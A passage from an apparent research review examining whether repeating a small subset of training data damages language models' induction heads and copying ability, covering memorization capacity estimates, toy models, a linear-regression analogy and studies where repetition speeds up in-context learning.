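|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ters] in the last three cases of "Potters" | 1 | over 97% | under 4% | over 3.1 |
| [ley] in the second "Dursley" | 2 | 92% | 10% | 2.2 |
| [leys] in the second "Dursleys" | 2 | 44% | 4.9% | 2.2 |
| [ley] in "unDursleyish" | 2 | 68% | 0.4% | 5.1 |

"Potters" occurs four times in the paragraph, so a model could copy it the last three times. The control model is almost certain of the ending each time, while the repeated-data model nearly rules it out. This is the clearest of the token-level results. It shows that the repeated subset damaged copying, but not that it damaged induction heads, because a one-layer model of this kind has none and copies with skip-trigrams instead.

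The two-layer models do contain simple induction heads, and their results are more mixed. Even the control model gives [leys] a probability of only 44% in the second "Dursleys". This is understandable, because by then [ley] has followed [urs] three times and [leys] only once, so copying could produce either ending. Before "unDursleyish", [ley] has followed [urs] five times and [leys] twice, so a working induction head should favour [ley]. The researchers treat this word as a case of fuzzy copying because the name sits between "un" and "ish", but the pair [urs][ley] is still an exact match. The control model's odds on the right token are about 500 times those of the repeated-data model.

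The researchers chose these examples because they were striking. Across the whole paragraph, the two-layer repeated-data model was less obviously worse at names than its one-layer counterpart, and on a few names it gave the correct token slightly better odds than the control did, by a factor of about 1.1. The damage was therefore uneven, with the two-layer model failing badly on some names and handling others about as well as the control. One paragraph is too little text to show which kinds of name it fails on.

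### Logit attribution did not locate the fault

A two-layer model might fail to copy because its induction head contributes less than it should, or because other heads push the prediction toward other tokens while the induction head works normally. Hernandez and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations with logit attribution. In an attention-only model, each head adds its output directly to the sum that determines the logits, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier token raised or lowered a prediction through a particular head. The team compared these contributions in a control model and a damaged model, both run on the *Harry Potter* paragraph repeated twice.

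The main text reports that the comparison gave no clear evidence for either explanation. The appendix instead reports that both effects seem to happen weakly and that the losses on individual tokens were easier to learn from. In the plots, head 0 appeared to be the induction head in both models, and the other heads appeared more active in the damaged one. These are impressions from looking at coloured text, not measured differences.

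This was the study's only attempt to trace a damaged model's predictions back to particular heads, and it gave no clear answer. The paper shows that copying and prefix matching both got worse, but not how much of the decline in copying came from the decline in prefix matching. Its discussion suggests that a skip-trigram head had entirely replaced the induction head in the two-layer model that gained nothing from further copies, but the attribution analysis does not establish this.

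The fault could also lie one layer earlier, in the previous-token head. If that head got worse, the induction head's prefix-matching score would fall even if its own parameters were fine. Olsson and colleagues also scored previous-token heads, by the average share of attention that each position gives to the one just before it on ordinary text. The repeated-data paper reports no such scores.

### What a lower prefix-matching score can and cannot mean

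An induction head is defined by two behaviors, prefix matching and copying, which Olsson and colleagues score separately. To score copying, they show the model 25 random tokens, convert the head's output into its effects on the logits, and calculate how much of the total increase goes to the attended token. Hernandez and colleagues report only the prefix-matching score and use the *Harry Potter* test to measure copying by the model as a whole.

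In ordinary models this is a reasonable shortcut. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that the link was strongest among the highest-scoring heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that prefix matching alone is enough to identify induction heads. In Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98.

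Using the score to find induction heads is easier to justify than using it to measure how well a model copies. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress copying by adding a prefix-matching penalty to the training loss. When they applied the penalty to the training text itself, the score fell as intended, but the models still learned to copy random tokens. The heads had shifted their attention by one position and got the information from there, and the score doesn't measure attention to that position.

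*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a built-in copying component copied random sequences better than ordinary models but had fewer induction heads. With a cutoff of 0.3 and sequences of 128 tokens, they had only 4, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. A model with a low score or few induction heads can therefore still copy well if it has another way to do it. In the repeated-data runs, copying failed as well, so any alternatives those models had were not enough.

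*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples strengthen a given head. A measure based on prefix matching alone was worse than one based on the full head at finding the examples that promote induction. Damage to the part of the head that writes the copied token would therefore matter for copying, but a prefix-matching score would miss it. This is one reason the *Harry Potter* test could show more damage than prefix-matching scores do, though nobody has checked this in models trained on a repeated subset.

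Hernandez and colleagues do not specify whether a model's score is the average over its heads, the score of its best head or something else. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads in a 160-million-parameter model became much weaker while others became stronger, whereas the heads in a 14-million-parameter model mostly changed in the same direction. An average could hide opposing changes like those in the larger model, and the best head's score could stay high after many weaker heads had disappeared.

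### No replication of the head measurements so far

No study published up to December 2026 appears to have repeated the prefix-matching measurements on models trained with a repeated subset, so the finding that repeated data damages induction heads still rests on one company's 2022 models. Later papers cite it as established. For example, Vera Zúñiga (2026) uses it in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* to link repetition in training data to a model's copying circuits, but does not measure the heads again.

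Vera Zúñiga also explains why comparing induction heads across the two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, would be easy but would not work well as a test of the damage from repetition. One version was trained on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. The deduplicated Pile has only about 207 billion tokens, and both versions trained on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated models went through their corpus about 1.45 times, which replaces one kind of repetition with another. The duplicates in the Pile may also fall outside the harmful range of repeat counts, in which case even a comparison without this problem would find no damage.

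Aoyama and colleagues study a related question. They vary how often pairs of words recur in the training data and how reliably the second word follows the first, and find that both affect whether induction heads form. They do not repeat whole documents, so their work does not test the claim.

Chudnovsky and colleagues came closest to a replication. They used the same 10% repeated fraction and found the same peak in loss at an intermediate repeat count. But they measured only the loss on unseen text at the end of each run, and their paper mentions induction heads only when describing earlier work. Their models had 3 to 14 layers, which is deep enough for induction heads, and a prefix-matching test only requires running a trained model on random tokens.

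Some of those models may not have trained long enough to form induction heads, however. At 20 tokens per parameter, the four smallest saw between 0.7 and 1.9 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing also depends on batch size and context length, so these figures don't carry over exactly. The 344-million-parameter model, which saw about 6.9 billion tokens, would be a safer choice. A replication with smaller models would first have to check that the control models had formed induction heads.

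## Does memorization displace the copying circuit?

Hernandez and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why so small a subset does so much harm, and why copying suffers most. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. At the worst repeat count, the model memorizes the repeated subset.
2. Memorizing it uses a large part of the model's capacity.
3. Some of that capacity comes from the induction heads.
4. The weakened heads account for much of the lost performance.

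The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Why memorizing can pay

Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, so it can favour a change that makes most predictions slightly worse if it makes a few much better. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with the round figures of 2.0 nats per token for an 800-million-parameter model, 2.2 for one half that size and 0 for fully memorized text. Suppose 10% of the training tokens come from the repeated subset, and memorizing it costs the model the equivalent of half its parameters. The average training loss is then

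$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly below the 2.0 the model would have without memorizing anything. The trade lowers the training loss, even though it makes the model worse on all other text.

Memorizing lowers the average loss only if the loss on the other 90% rises by less than 0.22 nats. With the paper's other figure for the damaged model, 340 million parameters, the loss on fresh text would be about 2.25 and the average about 2.02, slightly worse than without memorizing. The numbers are too rough to determine whether memorizing lowers the average.

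The calculation also takes the damage as given. It shows that memorizing can lower average training loss even if it halves the model's effective size, but not why it would do that much damage. In general, memorizing lowers average training loss as long as the loss on fresh text rises by less than $fL/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the repeated fraction and $L$ the ordinary loss. At a repeated fraction of 50%, that limit is 2.0 nats, while the measured tenfold drop in effective size corresponds to about 0.7. For the 344-million-parameter model that Chudnovsky and colleagues trained, the limit is about 0.33 nats and the worst measured rise about 0.08. So the limit doesn't predict how large the damage will be.

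It also doesn't explain the hump, because the repeat count appears nowhere in the sum. The benefit of memorizing is the same whether the model sees 1 billion tokens 10 times or 1 million tokens 10,000 times. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge this gap and address it with an argument about capacity. If the subset is large and repeated only a few times, the model may have neither the capacity nor the exposure to memorize it. If the subset is tiny, the model can memorize it using little capacity. For subsets between these extremes, memorizing is possible but takes up a lot of capacity.

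### The model does memorize the subset

The first step is well supported. In the 2022 runs, the worst damage and the long plateaus in the learning curves both came at about the point where the loss on the repeated subset approached zero. A loss near zero on these documents almost certainly reflects memorization. The researchers suggest watching for this drop as a warning sign.

Memorization alone can't explain the damage. Models trained on a tiny subset repeated thousands of times also memorize it, yet they lose less performance. The explanation therefore depends on how much of the model's capacity it takes to memorize the subset.

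### How much of the model the subset fills

Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives an 800-million-parameter model a capacity of about 2.9 billion bits. At a loss of 2.0 nats (2.9 bits) per token, memorizing the 100 million tokens of the worst subset would take about 290 million bits, or roughly a tenth of that capacity.

The 3.6 figure is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per parameter, in tiny transformers with vectors of 10 to 22 numbers. Both teams trained models on random data and recorded the most that any of them stored, so both figures are lower bounds on how much a model can store. The table gives the shares for three models at their worst repeat counts.

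| Model | Worst subset | Information to store | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits | Share at 0.78 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million parameters (2022) | 100 million tokens | 290 million bits | 10% | 46% |
| 344 million parameters (2026) | 4.5 million tokens | 19 million bits | 1.5% | 7% |
| 34 million parameters (2026) | 50,000 tokens | 0.35 million bits | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Excluding the large vocabulary matrices of the two 2026 models raises their shares to no more than about 15%. Only the 2022 model comes close to "a large fraction", and only under the lower estimate of capacity. If memorization only made a tenth of an 800-million-parameter model unavailable, leaving 720 million parameters, the loss should rise by only about 0.03 nats, but the measured rise was about 0.2.

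The location of the peak doesn't fit a simple storage limit either. When Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of different sizes, test loss peaked as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell once the dataset exceeded it. They attribute the improvement to the model having to find what examples share when it can no longer store them one by one. If the same limit applied to the repeated subset, the 800-million-parameter model's peak would be at about 1 billion tokens shown 10 times, but it was at roughly 100 repeats. The 344-million-parameter model's peak would be at about 2 repeats instead of 155. The comparison is loose because Morris and colleagues repeated the whole dataset and mixed in no fresh data.

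Capacity figures describe how densely a model can store information after very long training on that information alone. A model that sees a document 100 times among billions of other tokens may store it far less efficiently, and most of its capacity is already in use. Memorization could therefore still take up much of the model, but nobody has measured this in models trained this way, and the available estimates mostly suggest a small share.

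### A cost that does not depend on storage

Memorized text could also interfere with the rest of training, even if it takes up few bits. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in Pythia, a family of open models. At a series of checkpoints, they calculated how an update from each piece of training text would change the loss on a given sequence. They compared sequences that the final model could reproduce with those it could not, and separated sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data from rarer ones.

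The cosine between a training update and the direction that lowers the loss on a sequence fastest is positive if the update helps with that sequence and negative if it hurts. For frequently repeated sequences that the model had memorized, the cosine with their own updates was 0.3 to 0.4 through most of training, compared with about 0.18 for sequences it had not memorized. But the memorized sequences' cosine with updates from the rest of the data turned negative early and kept falling, so training on other text kept overwriting them until further copies restored them. Memorized sequences that occurred only a few times had a cosine near zero with the other updates, which may be why they stayed memorized without many copies.

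If learning from fresh text raises the loss on a repeated passage, then, at least for small updates, learning the repeated passage again raises the average loss on fresh text. Eichin and colleagues did not measure this second effect, so its size is unknown. The increase would have little to do with how many bits the repeated text contains. They also found that the overwriting gets weaker in larger models.

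Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) saw this pattern more directly in *Memorization Sinks*. They showed a model the same sequence every 40 training steps, and its loss on that sequence repeatedly fell and rose again.

### Displacement in a toy model

The third step, in which memorization takes capacity from induction heads, is the displacement claim. The evidence for it in the 2022 study is that the model's copying and prefix-matching scores get worse while it memorizes the subset. The attempt to trace the damage to particular heads was inconclusive. As future work, Hernandez and colleagues list measuring the parameters that memorization takes up and observing the competition with induction heads.

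The clearest example of something like displacement comes from a much simpler network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a model to compress inputs with 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. With a small dataset, the model represented each training example as its own direction in the two-dimensional space. With a large dataset, it represented five of the features as directions arranged in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Test loss peaked at intermediate dataset sizes.

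Adam Jermyn added an experiment in which one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model gave this example its own direction, which replaced one of the five general features.

Half a year later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) corrected part of this picture, reporting that the confusing behaviour at intermediate dataset sizes came from poor optimization. With better-chosen learning rates, memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The update does not mention Jermyn's repetition experiment, but that experiment used a far smaller dataset, so a better-trained model would probably have memorized clusters of examples and had no pentagon of features for the repeated example to disrupt. In any case, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters does not have to drop a feature to fit something else, as a network with room for only five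 features does.

### Where Pythia keeps repeated text

If memorized text and the copying circuit compete for the same parameters, they should be in the same parts of the model. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia learns repeated sequences mostly in its lower layers, with the strongest effect in the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). The overwriting was also concentrated there. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so some overlap is possible.

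Researchers checked that they had found the right parameters by setting the most influential ones to zero, leaving the input embeddings unchanged. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 20,000 parameters (0.002%) was enough to stop it from reproducing any of the memorized sequences in the sample, and the loss on control sequences changed by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, and in models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the reproduction. The researchers describe a shared memorization mechanism in a first-layer attention head.

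Eichin and colleagues don't report what kind of head this is. If it were also a previous-token head, memorization and copying would share a component, and displacement could plausibly happen there. They also excluded sequences with internal repetition, where copying from context would help, and did not test copying after disabling the head.

A model may store memorized text across many layers but need one head to retrieve it. Losing that head could make the text hard to retrieve without erasing it, so the small number of parameters doesn't mean that the memorized text takes up little space.

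### Removing memorized text without harming the rest

Ghosal and colleagues found it harder to separate memorized text from general ability. They trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories shown once and 100 shown 128 times. In a second version, they added strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then tried two methods of finding and removing the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One worked well on the random strings but poorly on the ordinary stories, and the other damaged the model more when the target was ordinary stories. They argue that a model memorizes natural text by building on the same mechanisms it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not converge to a solution that separates memorization from general ability.

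The two studies use different tests, which may be why they seem to disagree. Eichin and colleagues count a sequence as forgotten if the model gets even one of 32 tokens wrong. Ghosal and colleagues measure the loss on the whole sequence, which can stay very low even when the model no longer reproduces the sequence exactly. So it is probably easy to stop a model from reciting a passage exactly, but hard to raise its loss to that of a passage it has never seen.

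Memorization may use the copying circuit without damaging it. In the story experiment, loss fell on both the repeated and the unseen stories, and the model did better than one trained without the repeated stories. But the model trained without them had less text to learn from, and data was scarce in this experiment, at only about 16 million tokens. This is very different from the 2022 comparison, in which the control model got fresh text in place of the copies.

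In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied the pressure to memorize while keeping the data and architecture fixed. They mixed the ordinary training loss with a sharpened version, which divides the logits by a temperature of 0.1 and so penalizes predictions that are less than nearly certain. As they increased the weight of the sharpened loss, models correctly answered more of the benchmark questions planted in their training data. Accuracy on unseen questions barely changed. For DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, it went from 43.6% to 43.1% on one science benchmark.

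This counts against the idea that any extra memorization must reduce general ability. It is weaker evidence about the worst repeat count, because the planted set held only 50 questions per benchmark. Zhang and Emami also did not measure copying or induction heads, and copying could get worse while multiple-choice accuracy stayed level. They did find a general change in their models' sampled outputs, which became more alike as the pressure rose.

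### Whether the heads form first

"Displaces" suggests that a working induction head forms first and memorization then replaces it. Hernandez and colleagues report no head scores measured during training, so the heads might instead have failed to form properly.

With 100 repeats spread over 100 billion tokens, a model sees each repeated document about once per billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when this model would have seen each document only a few times. The heads would therefore probably form before the model had memorized much, and any damage would come later. With thousands of repeats, memorization could come first. In Pythia, heavily repeated sequences began to separate from the others after only 256 steps, or about half a billion tokens. Recording the prefix-matching score at regular intervals during training would show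 which of these happens.

### One-layer models show the same peak

The last step in the argument is that weakened induction heads account for much of the lost performance. But they can't explain the loss peak in one-layer attention-only models, because those models can't implement the induction circuit.

A looser version of the claim may still be true, which is that memorization damages whatever means of copying a model has. One-layer models copy with skip-trigrams, and the repeated subset damaged those too, as the failure to complete "Potters" showed. The result also doesn't rule out that broken induction heads in deeper models add to a loss that would have risen anyway.

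How much damaged induction heads add to the loss is unknown. At a repeated fraction of 50%, the 800-million-parameter model's loss rose by about 0.7 nats. When induction heads form in ordinary training, the model's advantage in loss on the 500th token over the 50th grows by roughly 0.25 nats. These numbers measure different things, but they make it unlikely that lost copying explains most of the damage at high repeated fractions. It could explain much of the damage at 3%, where loss rises by only about 0.04 nats in total and copying worsens much more than general loss. One could test this by sorting the tokens of unseen text into those a model could copy from earlier in the context and those it could not, then measuring how much of the extra loss falls on each group.

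### The same peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a model with no layers or attention. Each input $x$ has $p$ independent, normally distributed coordinates, and its label is an exact weighted sum of them. The model uses only the first $m$ coordinates and fits their $m$ coefficients by least squares. It is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out variables that affect the label. In a finite sample, the effect of the omitted coordinates correlates by chance with the included ones, and least squares fits these chance correlations as if they were real patterns.

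The training set has $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each. Let $C_u$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ over the unique examples, using only the visible coordinates, and $C_d$ the same sum over the repeated examples, counting each once. If $\beta_{\text{out}}$ holds the true weights of the hidden coordinates, the expected test loss is

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(G^{-1}SG^{-1}\right)\right],$$

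where $G=C_u+rC_d$ and $S=C_u+r^2C_d$.

The 1 is the error that no learner could avoid without seeing the hidden coordinates. The trace is the extra error from accidental patterns.

A repeated example counts $r$ times in the fit, which gives the $rC_d$ in $G$. Its hidden part acts as noise, and all $r$ copies carry the same noise. With $r$ different examples, the noise would partly cancel and the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to $r$. Because identical noise does not cancel, the variance grows as $r^2$ instead, which puts an extra factor of $r$ in $S$. The learner gives the repeated example as much weight as $r$ independent ones, but averaging does not reduce its noise.

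An example shows how the peak arises. A learner has 100 coefficients and 10,000 training rows, of which 1,000 are copies from the repeated pool. Its extra error, as a multiple of $\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2$, is approximately as follows.

| Times each example appears | Distinct repeated examples | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

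The error recovers in the last row because the pool has become small relative to the learner's capacity, $m = 100$ coefficients. The learner can fit one example exactly with a slight adjustment in a single direction, which hardly affects its predictions for other inputs. Ten examples need ten such adjustments. As the number of examples approaches the number of coefficients, fitting them all exactly takes increasingly large coefficients. In the limit of endless copies, a pool of $d$ examples adds an error of about $d/(m-d-1)$, which is 0.01 for one example, 0.11 for ten and 10 for ninety.

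In Chudnovsky and colleagues' formula, adding copies of the same pool never lowers the loss, because every component of the trace grows with $r$ or stays level. This contradicts their statement that the loss can rise and fall with $r$ while $n$, $d$ and $m$ stay fixed. The loss does rise and then fall when the repeated share of the data is fixed, so that more copies mean a smaller pool. Chudnovsky and colleagues fix this share in their language-model experiments, as do Hernandez and colleagues.

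The regression also shows that a pool of repeated examples can do the most damage when it is much smaller than the learner's capacity. In the worked case, the pool has 10 examples and the learner has 100 coefficients. The low storage estimates for language models are therefore less puzzling than they first seem, but they are still evidence against the claim that memorizing must use much of the model.

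The analogy is a poor guide to where the peak falls. When the pool is small relative to $m$ and $m$ is small relative to $n$, the worst repeat count in the formula is about $n/m$, so doubling the amount of fresh data doubles it. In the language models, longer training barely changed the worst repeat count. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the regression as an explanatory toy model, which seems right.

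Given the regression and the one-layer models, a peak at an intermediate repeat count is not evidence that induction heads are involved, because we would expect one from many kinds of learner. But a regression has no copying ability to lose, so it can't explain why copying suffers more than everything else. This disproportionate damage to copying is still the best reason to take the displacement claim seriously.

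### Giving memorized text its own neurons

A test of the claim would have to change how much memorization competes with the copying circuit without changing the training data. Ghosal and colleagues have built most of the tool this needs. In their first attempt, repeated text could update only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text could update only the rest. This made the model worse on unseen text, and removing the memorization neurons afterwards made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

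Their second method, memorization sinks, worked better. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are active for all text. The other 30% form a pool, and each document activates its own subset of the pool, the same one every time it appears. Information specific to a document can build up in neurons that are inactive for most other text, while the shared neurons still learn from everything. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated and unseen stories. Loss on unseen stories was about the same as with ordinary training on the repeated data.

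Ghosal and colleagues wanted to remove memorized text and did not look at induction heads. To test displacement, one could train three models at the worst repeat count: an ordinary one, one with memorization sinks, and one whose sink neurons are selected at random each time a document appears. The random version has the same architecture and switches neurons on and off just as much, but it has no consistent set of neurons for storing each memorized document. Ghosal and colleagues found that isolation got much worse when half of the repeated documents had inconsistent selections. If memorization takes capacity from the copying circuit, the copying test and prefix-matching scores should recover only in the model with working sinks.

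However, the sinks are in MLP layers, and memorization and copying might compete for attention heads instead. If the result were negative, the experiment would need to be run again with spare heads reserved for repeated documents. The two-layer attention-only models have no MLP layers, so reserving heads would be the only option there.

A complementary experiment would be to take a control model after its induction heads have formed, freeze those heads and the previous-token heads that feed them, and continue training on the repeated mixture. If the model then memorized the repeated subset more slowly or less completely, that would be good evidence that memorization normally uses those parameters. If copying survived but the loss on unseen text peaked as high as before, damage to the heads could not have caused much of that peak.

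## When repetition helps induction heads form

In several experiments, repetition has made transformers better at using their context or led them to learn to do so sooner. Differences in what was repeated, and in whether the model could have memorized the answer, explain most of the apparent conflict with the damage that Hernandez and colleagues found.

### Repeated characters in a sequence of images

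In the oldest of these studies, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth, whose label the model had to predict. The images were handwritten characters from many alphabets, and each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that giving the most common label wouldn't work. The other sequences contained random characters.

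A model can label the last image of a bursty sequence by finding the label in the context or by using a label it learned earlier in training. The researchers tested these abilities separately. One test used new characters with labels that changed from sequence to sequence, and the other used familiar characters that were absent from the context. Models trained on more bursty sequences did better on the new characters and worse on the familiar ones.

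For models to learn to use the context, the training data needed many rare characters as well as burstiness. With 90% bursty sequences, models got better at using the context as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. When there are few characters, each one recurs often across training with the same label, so memorising that label is more useful. Models also used the context more when each character had several possible labels but kept only one of them within a sequence. In this setting, repetition favoured using the context when it occurred within a sequence, but favoured memorisation when it occurred across sequences with a fixed label.

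Some models first learned to use the context and then relied on it less as training went on. This resembles displacement, but Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour, not induction heads. They also found that when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with about the same skew as words in natural language, a single model could both remember the common characters and look up new ones in the context.

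### Repeated word pairs in text

Aoyama and colleagues studied the question in natural language. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with about 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text and measured the attention heads' prefix-matching scores. To vary repetition without breaking the syntax, they cut the text into chunks and controlled how many chunks contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. With more such chunks, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and the strongest head ended with a higher score. When only 30% of the chunks had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

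When the score began to climb did not clearly depend on the amount of repetition. The correlation between the two was −0.64, which suggests earlier formation with more repetition, but the p-value was 0.12. The correlation between repetition and the steepness of the climb was 0.93, with a p-value of 0.002. Judging from these p-values, there were only about seven runs, one at each level of repetition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on timing.

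A repeated token is useful to an induction head only if the same token tends to follow it again. Aoyama and colleagues therefore distinguish frequency, the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, from reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of them, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

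The researchers then generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set both quantities in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Reliability mattered more. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces just as many repeated pairs as the reverse, but heads formed only in the first case. With a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied would be wrong nine times out of ten. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

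$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378},$$

so text with a frequency of 0.1 needs a reliability of about 0.37, and text with a frequency of 0.01 needs about 0.89.

With both quantities at 0.9, the heads had very strong prefix matching but copied less well than in some runs with less repetition, raising the right token's logit by a smaller amount. Repetition alone was also not enough. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, though other measures showed partial induction.

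### Why repetition speeds up the learning of sparse attention

An induction head has to put most of its attention on one token out of possibly thousands. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains why this takes so long to learn and how two kinds of repetition speed up the learning.

Their simplest model receives $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and must output a fixed linear transformation of the last one. It has to learn both the transformation and where to attend, and each is hard to learn without the other. At first the model attends equally to all $T$ positions, so the last vector gets only $1/T$ of the attention and the signal for learning the transformation is weak. Until the model has learned some of the transformation, attending to the right position does not lower the loss. Once both start to improve, each speeds up the other. The loss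 therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The length of the flat stretch grows roughly as $T\sqrt{d}$.

Repetition within a sequence makes the relevant vector easier to find. If the vector appears $B$ times in a sequence of length $T$, its copies together get $B/T$ of the attention from the start, which strengthens the signal for both parts. The training plateau shrinks to about $T\sqrt{d}/B$, so it is a quarter as long with four copies as with one.

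Repetition across sequences works less directly. Zucchet and colleagues put the same special vector in the relevant position in a share $p$ of the sequences and left the rest of each sequence random. This has the following effects:

1. The model quickly learns how to transform the special vector, because it recurs so often.
2. Attending to the relevant position now lowers the loss on the sequences that contain this vector, so attention begins to concentrate there.
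3. The relevant position is the same in all the other sequences, so the model also receives a clearer signal from them and learns the rest of the transformation sooner.

The flat stretch then scales as

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.25$, it is about half as long as without repetition. By the same formula, there is no gain until $p$ passes about 0.03. The gain is temporary, because a model trained this way sees less of everything else and so learns more slowly in the long run.

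In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that an induction head in a minimal two-layer transformer takes time proportional to the square of the context length to form. This offers some support for the idea that the search is the slow part.

### A recall task with and without repetition

Zucchet and colleagues tested both kinds of repetition on a task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. The model sees pairs of tokens, then one token from an earlier pair, and must give that token's partner. After YI AX UR ZY CA Z, for example, the answer is Y. For in-context repetition, they included the pair containing the answer several times in the sequence. For repetition across sequences, they picked two tokens and used them as the final token more often than the others.

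In-context repetition made the ability appear up to about 4 times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to about 2 times sooner. The researchers measured both speed-ups on sequences without repetition, so easier test questions alone don't explain them. They timed when accuracy reached 5%, which gives little evidence of how good the model eventually becomes.

Too much repetition led to strategies that did not generalize. If the answer's pair appears two or more times in the context, a model can succeed by choosing the most frequent partner, without matching the final token to anything. This strategy fails when every pair appears only once. In some heavily repeated runs, however, accuracy on sequences without repetition began to rise late in training, probably because a few such sequences remained in the training data.

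In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the partners changed in every sequence, so the model could not memorize a fixed partner even for the two favoured tokens. Hernandez and colleagues instead repeated documents in a language model's training data, so every token in a repeated document had the same successor each time and the model could memorize it.

The recall task also differs from ordinary text. Longer contexts delayed learning in the recall task, but induction heads generally formed after fewer updates with longer contexts in Aoyama and colleagues' language models. Longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated pairs, and each update covers more tokens, which probably outweighs the difficulty of searching a longer context. The difference between the tasks may also explain why in-context repetition clearly sped up learning in one study but not in the other.

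### Repeated examples in arithmetic

One result is harder to reconcile with the damage because the experiment was very similar to those that repeat a subset of the training data. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) trained transformers with 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each model's score was the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that it predicted correctly. After 600 million fresh examples, the average score was 25. When a quarter of the examples came from a random set of 50,000, each shown about 3,000 times, the score was 67.

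The effect was larger for multiplication modulo 67. None of the 30 models trained on fresh examples learned the task within the same budget, but 58% of models did when a quarter of their training examples came from a repeated set of 2.5 million, each shown about 60 times. Choosing the repeated examples carefully worked little or no better than choosing them at random. Each batch had to mix repeated and fresh examples, and training only on a small repeated set led to overfitting.

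Repetition helped here even though the answers were fixed and the models could have memorized them. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Less Data, Faster Training*. They studied several such tasks, including modular addition and parity, where the label is the product of a few entries in a list of 1s and −1s and the model isn't told which entries. In one parity task, a network trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps. Training on all of the roughly 1 million possible inputs took over 2,000 steps, and each step used 64 times as much compute.

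They attribute the speed-up to chance patterns in a small random sample, which make some layers grow faster early in training and so strengthen the learning signal for the others. Training on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit didn't require the examples to contain correct information about the task. Adjusting the initial weights or the learning rate of each layer removed much of the advantage. Repetition here seems to help a network overcome a poor starting point, much as it does in Zucchet and colleagues' model.

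Charton and Kempe think similar effects may already occur in language model training, because web text and code contain so many copies. That is possible, but their baseline model learns very little within its training budget, so anything that helps it start learning produces a large gain. A language model trained on fresh text learns without such help. Induction heads normally form in the first one or two percent of a large model's training, so forming them in half the time would save at most about 1% of the run. The model would then have the rest of training to memorize the repeated text.

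*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repeated tokens in language pretraining as still useful for learning, but with an overfitting penalty that grows faster than linearly. The penalty is higher for larger models and smaller amounts of distinct text. The paper covers repetition of a whole dataset, so it doesn't show what happens to induction heads when only a small subset repeats.

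### Ten copies in one document

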